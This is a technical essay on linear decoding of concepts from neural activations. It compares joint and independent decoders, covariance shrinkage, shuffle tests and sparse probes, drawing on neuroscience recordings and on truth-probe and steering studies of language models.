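When δ = (1, 1), the units are equally informative and both decoders weight them equally, so ignoring the correlation does not reduce performance. The correlation still lowers the squared d-prime, which would be 2 without it, because the two units share most of their noise and adding them together cancels very little of it.

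When δ = (1, 0), the second unit has the same distribution in both classes and is useless by itself, but using it raises the joint decoder's accuracy by 11 percentage points. As in the earlier example, where sentence length raises both units but sport raises only the first, the second unit measures noise that also affects the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit from the first leaves the difference between the class means at 1 but cuts the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the squared difference divided by the variance rises from 1 to 1/0.36 = 2.78.

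For example, say the mean activation is (1, 0) for sport sentences and (0, 0) for other sentences, and a long sentence about cooking has the activation (1.2, 1.5). The independent decoder compares 1.2 with the cut-off of 0.5 and predicts "sport". The joint decoder calculates 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0 and correctly predicts "not sport".

When δ = (1, 0.2), the second unit's activation is slightly higher for sport sentences, but the joint decoder still gives the unit a negative weight because it is more useful for removing noise than as evidence of sport. So the sign of a weight doesn't tell us whether a unit rises or falls with the concept. The independent decoder gives the second unit a small positive weight and is less accurate than it would be using the first unit alone, because the extra signal is too small to make up for the shared noise that comes with it.

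### When ignoring correlations is costly

Neuroscientists have long studied the same problem in recordings from pairs of neurons. In *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*, Hofmann and Chacron (2018) distinguish signal correlations from noise correlations. Signal correlations describe how two neurons' average responses change together as the stimulus changes, while noise correlations describe how their responses vary together when the stimulus stays the same. If both correlations have the same sign, the noise spreads the responses along the line that joins the mean responses to two stimuli, so the responses to those stimuli overlap more. If the signs are opposite, they overlap less.

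In the example with δ = (1, 1), changing the correlation from 0.8 to −0.8 raises the squared d-prime from 1.11 to 10 and accuracy from 70% to 94%. The independent decoder also reaches the full 10. Correlations can therefore greatly change how much information the units carry, even when a decoder can extract all of it without modeling them.

The principal axes of $\Sigma$ explain both effects. These are perpendicular directions along which the within-class variation is uncorrelated. If $e_k$ is a unit vector along axis *k* and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along it, then

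$$d'^2_{\text{joint}} = \sum_k \frac{(e_k^\top\delta)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

For the two units with a correlation of 0.8, the principal axes are (1, 1), with a variance of 1.8, and (1, −1), with a variance of 0.2. When δ = (1, 0), half of its squared length lies along each axis, so the joint decoder's squared d-prime is 0.5/1.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 0.28 + 2.50. Ninety per cent of this comes from the axis with less noise. When the units have equal variances, ignoring correlations does not reduce d-prime if δ lies along a principal axis, as (1, 1) does. If δ has components along several axes with different variances, the independent decoder gives too much weight to the noisy ones.

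The length of δ is therefore a poor guide to how well a concept can be decoded. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, but with a correlation of 0.8 their squared d-primes are 1.11 and 10. They differ by a factor of nine, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) derives a similar bound for the way language models represent numbers. Two sets of embeddings with the same signal strength can produce very different probe accuracies if their within-class covariances differ.

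In language models, variance can differ greatly from one axis to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the LDA direction separating sycophantic answers from others in a Gemma model accounted for only 0.1% of the total variance. After that direction was removed, the largest remaining component accounted for 46.6%.

Hofmann and Chacron also stress that weak correlations can matter a great deal in large populations. Take 1,000 units, each with a mean difference of 0.2 and a variance of 1. If they were uncorrelated, the squared d-prime would be 40 and a decoder would almost never be wrong. With a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair, it is

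$$d'^2 = \frac{1000 \times 0.2^2}{1 + 999 \times 0.05} = 0.79,$$

an accuracy of 67%, and no number of additional units would raise it above 0.80. Because all the units are alike, the joint decoder does no better than the independent one.

If half of the units instead have a mean difference of 0.3 and the other half 0.1, the average is the same as before, but the joint decoder can subtract one half from the other. This cancels the shared noise and keeps part of the signal. The joint decoder then has a squared d-prime of 11.3 and an accuracy of 95%, compared with 1.2 and 71% for the independent decoder. This example seems more relevant because real units are never exactly alike, although it assumes that the joint decoder uses the exact covariance.

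### Linear does not mean independent

Linear discriminant analysis estimates $\Sigma$ explicitly. Logistic regression never does, but it still takes correlations into account. For two Gaussian classes of equal size with the same covariance, the log-odds that an activation $x$ belongs to the first class are

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}$$

The squared terms cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$, which leaves a linear function, the same form that logistic regression fits. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, with unlimited data from such classes, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA.

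The training steps show how this happens. Each step of gradient descent in logistic regression changes the weight of unit *j* in proportion to the average of $(y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij}$, the probe's error on an example times the unit's value. The weights interact because $p_i$ depends on all the units. If all weights start at zero and δ = (1, 0), the first step raises the first unit's weight and leaves the second's unchanged, because the second unit has the same mean in both classes. The probe now gives long sentences too high a probability of being about sport. The second unit is high in those sentences, so the next steps push its weight below zero.

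"Linear" describes how a decoder calculates its score, and "independent" describes how it gets its weights, so LDA and logistic regression are linear but not independent.

Logistic regression and LDA no longer match when there are fewer examples than units. Sadeghi and Becker note that in that case, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes as the penalty approaches zero. With a very strong penalty, it tends towards the difference in means, as the previous section showed.

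### The choice of axes

Whether two units are correlated depends on the axes we use to describe the activations. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees for the earlier pair with δ = (1, 0), the new units are $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, their correlation is zero, and the mean difference is (0.71, 0.71). The independent decoder divides each difference by its variance and now gets a squared d-prime of 2.78, which is the best possible. Its accuracy rises from 69% to 80%, although the rotation doesn't change the information in the activations.

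The joint decoder gets 2.78 with either set of axes, since $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ has the same value in any coordinates. Rotation doesn't change the performance of the plain difference in means either, but it gets only 1.00 in this example. It treats all directions as equally noisy, so it doesn't benefit from a low-noise unit.

Rotating the activations onto the principal axes of their within-class covariance $\Sigma$ always makes the units uncorrelated within a class. Finding those axes requires an estimate of $\Sigma$, so the rotation doesn't avoid modelling the correlations. But because rotating the axes can remove correlations, "the units are independent" is a claim about a particular set of axes. The claim is more natural for the neurons in a feed-forward layer, where the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, than for the residual stream, which has no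 preferred axes.

### The direction of truth and the best truth probe

Marks and Tegmark used the same geometry to explain why a good probe may not point along the direction of the concept it detects. They suppose that true and false statements differ along a truth direction. The statements also vary in a feature that is unrelated to truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. This feature averages out within each class, so the difference in means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature.

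The two units with δ = (1, 0) are another example of this, with truth in place of sport. Truth lies along (1, 0), and the other feature lies along (1, 1) because it raises both units equally. If the other feature were the only source of noise, the best weights would be (1, −1), perpendicular to that feature. Because each unit also has some noise of its own, the best weights are (1, −0.8), which point 39 degrees away from truth.

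Multiplying the LDA weights by the covariance of the activations gives a multiple of δ, so we can recover the direction along which the classes differ. Sadeghi and Becker apply this result from neuroimaging. In the example, $\Sigma(1, -0.8)^\top = (0.36, 0)^\top$, which points along truth again.

This difference matters for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked whether each was true. They shifted the activations along each probe's direction, far enough to raise the average false statement's probe score to the average true statement's. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it normally does for true ones, or the reverse.

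| Model | Probe, trained on statements about cities | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-70B | Difference in means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference in means had a much larger effect on the answers in the 13B model. The two methods were much closer in the 70B model. In newer models, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best truthfulness probe steered answers only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means, with the same side effects on unrelated text. In the two-unit example, a shift along (1, −0.8) that raises the probe score by the right amount is (0.61, −0.49). This shift moves the activation only 61% of the way along the truth direction and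 also changes the second unit, which is unrelated to truth.

The difference in means, δ, is not the best direction to read, but it carries all the information that a linear decoder can use. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor does better than a constant. Removing δ from the activations makes the means equal, so it should reduce any linear probe to guessing. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tested this on probes that detect false statements by language models, and detection fell to chance (0.499).

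In the same experiments, logistic regression with an L2 penalty performed better than reading along δ. It reached an AUROC of 0.952, whereas d-prime along δ was 1.2–1.6, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80–0.87 if the scores are Gaussian. The extra performance presumably comes from units that help to cancel noise, like the second unit in the example.

### Truth probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

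Marks and Tegmark call their difference-in-means classifier a mass-mean probe. One version uses δ alone, and the other applies a correction for covariance, using $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which makes it LDA. They used the corrected version only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset. For other test sets, such as Spanish translations after training on statements about cities, they used δ alone. In those tests, mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression in the 7B model and about equally well in the 13B and 70B models. The experiment doesn't show whether the correction helps or harms on unfamiliar data.

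*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested both versions on unfamiliar data. The study trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and evaluated each probe on all the datasets. It scored a probe on a new dataset by dividing its accuracy by that of the best kind of probe trained on that dataset. The probe that generalised best used a difference in means and scored 92.8% on average. Most methods generalised about equally well, but LDA was clearly the worst, even though it beat the difference in means on data from its own training set. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same pattern, according to a reply one of them left on the post.

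A likely explanation is that the correlations change between datasets. The weights (1, −0.8) use the second unit to predict the noise in the first. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0 on new data, subtracting the second unit adds noise instead of removing it. The joint decoder's squared d-prime then drops from 2.78 to 0.61, below the independent decoder's 1.00. In this example, the joint weights are better only when the correlation is above 0.4. Covariance seems to matter for transfer more generally. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the angles between truth probes almost perfectly predict how well the probes transfer, once the angles are weighted by the covariance of the test data.

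Poor estimates of the covariance may also have contributed. The study used only 400 training questions per probe, while the residual stream of the 13B model has 5,120 entries. With fewer examples than units, the estimated variance is exactly zero in many directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

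A small λ keeps most of the covariance correction, and a very large one gives the difference in means. In the two-unit example, λ = 1 changes the weights from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4). The squared d-prime is then 1.92 when the correlation is 0.8 and 0.86 when it is zero. The decoder therefore performs somewhat worse on data like the training data, but loses less if the correlation disappears.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best λ was about one to three times the average within-class variance of a unit for both concepts in all three models. The gain was largest in Gemma, where the AUROC for truthfulness rose from 0.596 with the difference in means to 0.968. If the scores are Gaussian, d-prime rose from 0.34 to 2.6. Some of this gain may come from correcting for unequal variances rather than for correlations. The comparison can't separate the two because it did not include a decoder that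 uses $D$ alone.

The Ledoit–Wolf estimator calculates from the data how far to shrink the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix, so researchers can use it instead of trying many values of λ. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used it in an LDA probe that distinguishes human writing from a language model's.

Even with shrinkage, the correction can hurt performance on familiar data. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared shrinkage LDA with a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a text to the class with the closest mean, using text embeddings and a few labelled examples per class. LDA did better in all 16 settings with E5-Mistral embeddings, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, but worse in all 16 with BGE-large embeddings. The paper suggests that distances in E5-Mistral's original space are a poor guide to class and that whitening corrects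 much of this, but it did not measure the geometry directly.

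## Testing whether modelling correlations pays

The formulas for joint and independent decoders assume that we know the mean and covariance of each class exactly. With real activations we have only estimates, so it is safer to measure how much the correlations contribute to accuracy than to calculate it. The usual method is to destroy the correlations by shuffling and see how the decoder's accuracy changes.

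Shuffling a set of activations randomly permutes each unit's values among the sport sentences, using a different random order for each unit. It does the same among the sentences that are not about sport. Each unit keeps the same values within each class, so its mean and variance in each class stay the same. But two units that both had high values on long sentences no longer tend to be high together.

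### Three accuracies

The test measures three accuracies with one kind of decoder, such as LDA. The joint accuracy comes from training and testing on real activations, and the shuffled accuracy from training and testing on shuffled activations. The blind accuracy comes from training on shuffled activations and testing on real ones, so the decoder cannot learn the correlations present in the test data.

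Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, distinguish two questions. The first is whether correlations change how much information the units carry, which we can test by comparing the joint accuracy with the shuffled accuracy. The second is whether a decoder loses anything by ignoring the correlations, which we can test by comparing the joint accuracy with the blind accuracy.

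The two-unit layer from the previous section shows that the answers can differ. Each unit has a within-class variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8, and the data are unlimited.

| Mean difference δ | Joint accuracy | Shuffled accuracy | Blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 70% | 76% | 70% |
| (1, −1) | 94% | 76% | 94% |
| (1, 0) | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| (1, 0.5) | 71% | 71% | 67% |

The correlation lowers the accuracy when δ = (1, 1) and raises it when δ = (1, −1), but the blind decoder is as accurate as the joint one in both cases. When δ = (1, 0), only a decoder that models the correlation benefits from it.

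The case δ = (1, 0.5) is the easiest to misread, because ignoring the correlation lowers accuracy by four percentage points even though shuffling makes no difference to it. The best weights for the real data are (1, −0.5), but the blind decoder uses (1, 0.5) and does worse than the first unit alone, which reaches 69%.

The data have to be split into training and test sets before shuffling, or values from test examples will end up in the training set. Shuffling has to stay within each class, because permuting values across classes would also destroy the differences in means. A single random permutation can give an unrepresentative result, so it is best to average over many.

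### What recordings from brains show

Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018), in *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, ran the full test on two brain areas that respond to visual motion. They showed anaesthetised marmosets fields of dots in which some dots drifted together, left or right, and the rest jumped at random. They used an LDA decoder to tell left from right based on the activity of 4 to 27 simultaneously recorded units. They measured the decoder's threshold, the share of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time, so a lower threshold is better.

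Both effects were small. Across 17 populations, removing the correlations lowered the threshold by a median of 2.7%, and ignoring them in the real data raised it by a median of 1.6%. By comparison, using the whole population instead of its best unit lowered the threshold by a median of 17%. The increase from ignoring correlations was statistically significant when the populations were analysed together, but not in any single population.

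The populations where correlations did the most harm were generally not the ones where modelling them helped, as we would expect from the two-unit examples. Shared noise along the mean difference, as with δ = (1, 1), lowers decoding accuracy, and no linear decoder can recover the loss.

The result was different in rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* (Adibi, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways of decoding the strength of a whisker vibration. Pooling adds up all the neurons' spikes with equal weights, while the paper's optimal decoder uses weights from LDA. The paper scores both by how far AUROC rose above chance.

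Shuffling improved pooling by an average of 44% in the largest populations, because the neurons' noise was positively correlated and adding their responses together preserved the shared noise. It changed the optimal decoder's score by only 0.9% on average, raising it in some populations and lowering it in others. But when Adibi and colleagues made the decoder blind by setting all the covariances between neurons to zero before calculating the weights, its score on real data fell by up to 30%. This looks like the case δ = (1, 0.5), where shuffling barely matters but modelling the correlations does. Overfitting seems to explain little of the result, since weights fitted on half the trials performed about 96% as well on the other half.

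The largest effects come from the retina. *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes* (Ruda, Zylberberg and Field, 2020) compares two models of rat retinal cells instead of shuffling data. Both models predict each cell's spikes from the image and the cell's own recent activity, but the coupled model also uses the spikes of neighbouring cells. The paper then inverts each model to estimate the brightness of a point in the image from the recorded spikes.

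| Cell type | Light | Extra information from the coupled model |
|---|---|---|
| OFF brisk-transient | Bright | 22% |
| OFF brisk-transient | Dim | 105% |
| OFF brisk-sustained | Bright | 3% |
| OFF brisk-sustained | Dim | 4% |

The brisk-transient cells had the strongest correlations, especially in dim light, where the independent decoder of a whole group usually did worse than a decoder of the group's central cell alone. In the groups where this happened, the single cell gave 75% more information on average. Ruda and colleagues explain that when one cell fires a burst of spikes, a decoder can reasonably infer that the light dimmed slightly. If all the cell's neighbours fire too, the independent decoder treats each burst as separate evidence and infers that the light dimmed a lot, although much of the activity may be shared noise.

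The exact percentages depend on how well the models describe the cells, and the models explained only about 60% of the variance in firing rates. But the single-cell decoder and the independent decoder used the same parameters for that cell, so a difference in fitting can't explain why the single-cell decoder did better. Ruda and colleagues also reproduced the failure with two simulated cells and a linear decoder.

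Results from the visual system of tadpoles fit the same pattern. In *Functional Clustering Drives Encoding Improvement in a Developing Brain Network*, Podgorski, Dunfield and Haas (2012) found that shuffling helped both kinds of decoder, but that ignoring correlations in the real data reduced accuracy. They warn that drifting responses during an experiment can make correlations look more useful than they are. According to *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017), much of the effect of shuffling depends on the angle between the difference in mean responses and the main direction of shared noise.

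These numbers come from small populations, and weak correlations can matter more in large ones, as in the earlier example with 1,000 units. In a model that Averbeck and colleagues describe, correlations of at most 0.1 change the information in a pair of neurons by less than 1% but cut the information in a population of a few thousand almost 25-fold.

### Weak correlations, strongly correlated populations

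Weak correlations between pairs can also have a large effect on which patterns of activity occur. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina during films of natural scenes and noted whether each cell fired in each window of 20 milliseconds. Ninety per cent of the correlations between pairs lay between −0.02 and 0.1, so treating any two cells as independent was usually accurate to within a few per cent. Treating the whole group as independent was very inaccurate. If the cells were independent, ten of them would fire in the same window about once in three weeks, but this happened several times a minute.

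The explanation could have been complicated interactions among many cells at once. To test this, Schneidman and colleagues built the most random distribution that matched each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation, which is called a pairwise maximum-entropy model. If $\sigma_i$ is +1 when cell *i* fires and −1 when it is silent, the probability of a pattern is

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j + \sum_i h_i\sigma_i\Big)$$

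The first sum counts each pair of cells once. $h_i$ is cell $i$'s own tendency to fire, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the coupling between cells $i$ and $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Ising model from the physics of magnetism. For ten cells, the model has 55 parameters to describe 1,024 possible patterns, and it captured about 90% of the total correlation among the cells.

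This doesn't tell us how much a decoder gains from modelling the correlations. Some of them arise because neighbouring cells respond to the same part of the film, and a pattern can be far more common than independence predicts without helping to tell two stimuli apart. But the model does show what kind of decoder would be needed. If the activations in each of two classes follow a model of this form, the log-odds of the first class are

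$$\sum_i \big(h^{(1)}_i-h^{(0)}_i\big)\sigma_i + \sum_{i<j}\big(J^{(1)}_{ij}-J^{(0)}_{ij}\big)\sigma_i\sigma_j + \text{constant}$$

When the couplings are the same in both classes, the second sum disappears and the best decoder is linear, as with Gaussian classes that share a covariance. The couplings still affect the weights, since a cell's average activity depends on its neighbours as well as on its own $h_i$. A decoder needs products of units only when the couplings differ between the classes.

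Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used the maximum-entropy principle to predict one neuron from others. The maximum-entropy model that matches only the neuron's average activity and its correlation with each input is a logistic regression. With well-chosen inputs, this model explained about 90% of the variability of a typical neuron in a mouse's hippocampus or visual cortex, and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. A logistic regression is a joint decoder without products, so in these recordings there was little left for interactions to explain. Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, are more cautious about pairwise models. They call the models' predictions extraordinarily successful in some cases, but ask whether the first examples were special.

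### What changes in an artificial network

An animal's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same picture, and this variation is the "noise" in "noise correlations". A trained language model usually produces the same activations each time it is given the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The variation within a class therefore comes from other properties of the inputs, such as the length, language and tone of a sentence about sport.

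The within-class covariance thus depends on the dataset as well as the network. If all the training sentences are the same length, length produces no shared variation, and nothing in the data would train a joint decoder to subtract it. A shuffle test could therefore show that correlations don't matter on those sentences but do matter on more varied text. Combining texts from two sources in the training set can create a problem like the drift the tadpole researchers warned about, because any units that respond to the source will be correlated within each class.

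Variation in the property itself can also create correlations. Some sentences are entirely about sport and others mention it in passing, so the activations in the sport class may be spread out along δ. Suppose the property varies in this way in both classes, adding $\varepsilon\,\delta\delta^\top$ to the covariance. Any decoder with weights $w$ then has a score variance of at least $\varepsilon(w^\top\delta)^2$, so

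$$d'^2 \leq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

however many units it reads. If the standard deviation of this variation is half the distance between the class means, ε is 0.25, d-prime can't exceed 2, and accuracy can't exceed 84% for Gaussian classes. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, studied correlations that limit information in the brain. In a language model, shuffling would break up this shared variation and could raise the accuracy a lot. That would be a sign that the property comes in degrees, and a more elaborate linear decoder would not help.

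Another difference is that a neuron is a natural unit in a brain, whereas in the residual stream a rotation can remove the correlations, as the previous section showed. For Gaussian classes with unlimited data, a shuffle test on the rotated activations would show no gap between the joint and blind decoders, so researchers have to specify the axes when they report a result for the residual stream.

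Shuffle tests of this kind seem to be rare for artificial networks, and a brief search found none that compared all three accuracies. The nearest example was *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy* (2019), which shuffled the activations of one channel (the values that one filter produces over an image) across images in an image network. The study measured how much the next layer's activations and the network's own accuracy changed. Because the shuffling ignored class, it removed the channel's information about the label as well as its correlations with other channels. The study therefore tests whether the network can do without the channel, but not whether a decoder benefits from correlations.

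The missing test would be easy to run, because it needs only saved activations and labels. It would also help to interpret the comparisons in the previous section, where LDA often beat the difference in means, perhaps partly because it corrects for units' unequal variances. Shuffling doesn't change those variances, so any gap between the joint and blind accuracies of a well-estimated decoder must come from the correlations.

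### The price of a joint decoder

With real data, a joint decoder has to estimate the correlations from training examples. The covariance matrix of a residual stream with 4,096 entries has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries, while an independent decoder needs only the 4,096 variances. A thousand training texts supply 4.1 million activation values, fewer than the number of covariance entries to estimate.

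Estimating even a single correlation takes a lot of data. *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* (Heller and David, 2022) simulated pairs of neurons. When the two neurons had a fairly strong covariance of 0.4, the decoder needed about 100 repetitions of each stimulus to stop overfitting. When the covariance was 0.04, the covariance estimate still had a standard deviation of about 0.14 after 100 repetitions, more than three times the true value.

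LDA makes these errors worse because it inverts the covariance matrix. Suppose 4,096 units are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, and we estimate their covariance from 8,192 examples. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the principal axes will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. LDA divides by these variances, so it will give directions that happened to vary little in the training data up to 34 times as much weight as others, although all directions are equally noisy.

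We can estimate how much this costs. For *p* units with Gaussian noise and *n* training examples, if we know δ exactly but have to estimate the covariance, LDA keeps on average a fraction of roughly

$$1 - \frac{p}{n}$$

of the best possible squared d-prime, provided that *n* is larger than *p*. With twice as many examples as units, half of it is lost. The joint decoder beats an independent decoder with accurate variances only if

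$$1-\frac{p}{n} > \frac{d'^2_{\text{ind}}}{d'^2_{\text{joint}}}$$

When δ = (1, 0) and the correlation is 0.8, the ratio on the right is 0.36. If 4,096 units had the same ratio, plain LDA would need about 6,400 examples to match the decoder that ignores correlations. If modelling the correlations would raise the squared d-prime by only 10%, LDA would need about 45,000. These figures leave out errors in estimating δ, which affect both decoders.

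Brain recordings can provide more training examples per unit than truth probes have. Chaplin and colleagues had 192 training trials for a median of 11 units, or about 17 trials per unit, while the comparison of truth probes in the previous section had only one training question for every 13 units.

### Shrinkage and fewer dimensions

The previous section described shrinking the covariance by adding a constant to its diagonal, which moves LDA towards the difference in means. We can instead shrink towards the diagonal matrix of variances:

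$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\hat D$$

This multiplies every correlation by 1 − α and leaves the variances unchanged. At α = 0 the result is plain LDA, and at α = 1 it is the independent decoder $D^{-1}\delta$.

This version makes it easier to tell whether modelling correlations helps. If an α close to 1 performs best on validation data, modelling the correlations isn't worthwhile with the data available. A large constant on the diagonal is harder to interpret because it suppresses differences in variance as well as correlations. The L2 penalty in logistic regression has the same drawback, although standardising the units first reduces it.

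Another approach is to estimate the covariance in only a few directions. Heller and David project the activations onto a plane that contains the difference in means and the direction of largest within-class variation. The covariance in this plane has three distinct entries, however many units there are. The direction of largest variation can be found even when the individual correlations are unreliable, because it combines evidence from all the units. In a simulation with 100 neurons and several sources of shared noise, about 50 trials were enough to estimate this direction well.

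They tested the method on 52 neurons from a ferret's auditory cortex. It detected a faint tone in noise better than the difference in means alone did, because part of the shared variation lay along the mean difference. The two methods were about equally good at distinguishing two quite different frequencies, for which the shared variation lay in other directions.

This should suit activations whose shared variation is concentrated in a few directions, but it is important to keep the difference in means as one of the dimensions. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not they separate the classes, and it did worse on Heller and David's recordings. It could discard a signal like the sycophancy direction from the previous section, which has 0.1% of the total variance.

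### When the independent decoder wins

An independent decoder can outperform a joint one even when the correlations are real and useful, because there are too few examples to learn them. This is most likely when there are fewer examples than units, many weak correlations and no dominant direction of shared variation. An independent decoder is also a reasonable choice when δ lies close to a principal axis, since even a perfect joint decoder would then gain little, or when the correlations are likely to change after training.

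The three accuracies can be misleading when data are scarce. A decoder trained on shuffled activations still fits all its weights together, and a small shuffled sample still contains chance correlations. The blind decoder therefore doesn't learn the true correlations but still has much of the same overfitting. To find out whether a simpler decoder would do better, we should also train one that never estimates correlations, such as $D^{-1}\delta$, and test it on the real data.

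It helps to repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data, say 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. If the joint decoder is less accurate than the independent decoder, $D^{-1}\delta$, at first but catches up as the data increase, the correlations are probably useful but hard to estimate from few examples. More labels, stronger shrinkage or fewer units may then make joint decoding worthwhile. If the two decoders level off at the same accuracy, the independent one is the better choice because it has fewer quantities to estimate and doesn't rely on the correlations staying the same.

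## Choosing a small set of units to read from

If a few dozen units carry most of the information about a property, a joint decoder that reads only those units needs far fewer examples to learn how they vary together. The covariance matrix of 50 units has 1,275 distinct entries, while that of a 4,096-unit residual stream has 8.4 million. A small set also shows where in a layer to look for the property, takes up little storage, and has few enough weights for a person to inspect. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, add that a probe with few weights has little capacity to memorise its training examples.

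### The best units may not make the best set

The obvious approach is to score each unit separately and keep the top few. Consider four units, each with a within-class variance of 1. The differences in mean between classes are 1 for units A and B, 0.8 for C and 0 for D, so A and B rank first and D ranks last. But A has a correlation of 0.95 with B, 0 with C and 0.8 with D. A alone gives an accuracy of 69%.

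| Units read | Squared d-prime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.03 | 69% |
| A and C | 1.64 | 74% |
| A and D | 2.78 | 80% |

B adds nothing to A because it carries the same signal and the same noise. D is useless alone, but it cancels noise in A, like the unit in the earlier example that responded only to sentence length. The best pair is therefore A and D, even though D ranks lowest individually.

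There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten units from 768, which is too many to try, so researchers rely on shortcuts.

### Rankings, penalties and greedy search

The fastest shortcut is to sort units by the absolute difference between their class means. Antverg and Belinkov call this ranking Probeless because it requires no probe (*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, 2021). This ranking would select A and B.

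Another shortcut is to train a linear probe on all the units and rank them by the absolute size of their weights. This can identify D, which gets a large negative weight. However, the ranking depends on the penalty used in training. An L2 penalty spreads weight over redundant units. If two identical units need a total weight of 1, the sum of squares is 1 when one unit has all of it but 0.5 when they share it equally. With ten identical units, each gets a tenth of the weight and may rank below a less informative unit.

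An L1 penalty adds up absolute weights instead of squares:

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The L1 penalty pushes a weight towards zero equally hard however small the weight is, so units that help too little get a weight of exactly zero. Among nearly identical units, it tends to keep one and drop the others. The decoder is then compact, but a dropped unit may contain the same information as one that was kept. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties.

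Greedy selection builds the set one unit at a time, each time adding the unit that most improves the decoder when combined with those already chosen. In the example it would choose A (or B, which ties with it) and then D. It can still miss units that are useful only as a pair. Two units with mean differences of 0.2 and −0.2 and a correlation of 0.95 give 54% accuracy each but 74% together, and greedy selection will pass over both if many single units do better than 54%. It is also slow for most probes. Choosing 50 of 768 units means training 768 probes for the first choice, 767 for the second and so on, 37,175 in total.

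### What one neuron can decode, and what takes several

A *k*-sparse probe is a linear probe that reads at most *k* units. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes on feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people.

For small *k*, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the candidates. For larger *k*, they trained a probe, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained, going from 256 neurons to one. Both procedures started from the neurons with the largest mean differences, so they might have excluded a noise-cancelling neuron like D before evaluating neurons together.

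A high score at *k* = 1 means a single neuron separates the examples. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only in French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

A low score at *k* = 1 that rises with *k* is harder to interpret, but it may be a sign of superposition. For example, three neurons in one early layer all responded to the phrase "social security", and each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases differed between neurons, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

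But the same pattern can arise when a feature is made up of simpler ones. A probe for athletes may need several neurons because each responds to a different sport. We can recognise this case by checking which neurons are active together, since only one sport neuron should respond to each athlete. That check doesn't help with a feature such as "living female footballer", because the neurons for being alive, being female and playing football would all be active at once, much as they would be in superposition.

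Good scores at *k* = 1 can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations in the wider text were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

### A Gaussian probe for any subset

We can't reduce the compute needed for greedy selection by training one linear probe on all the units and deriving the decoder for each subset from its weights. For example, the LDA weights for A and D together are (2.78, −2.22), but the correct weight for A alone is 1. If we drop D and keep the weight of 2.78 on A, the log-odds change 2.78 times too fast with A's activation.

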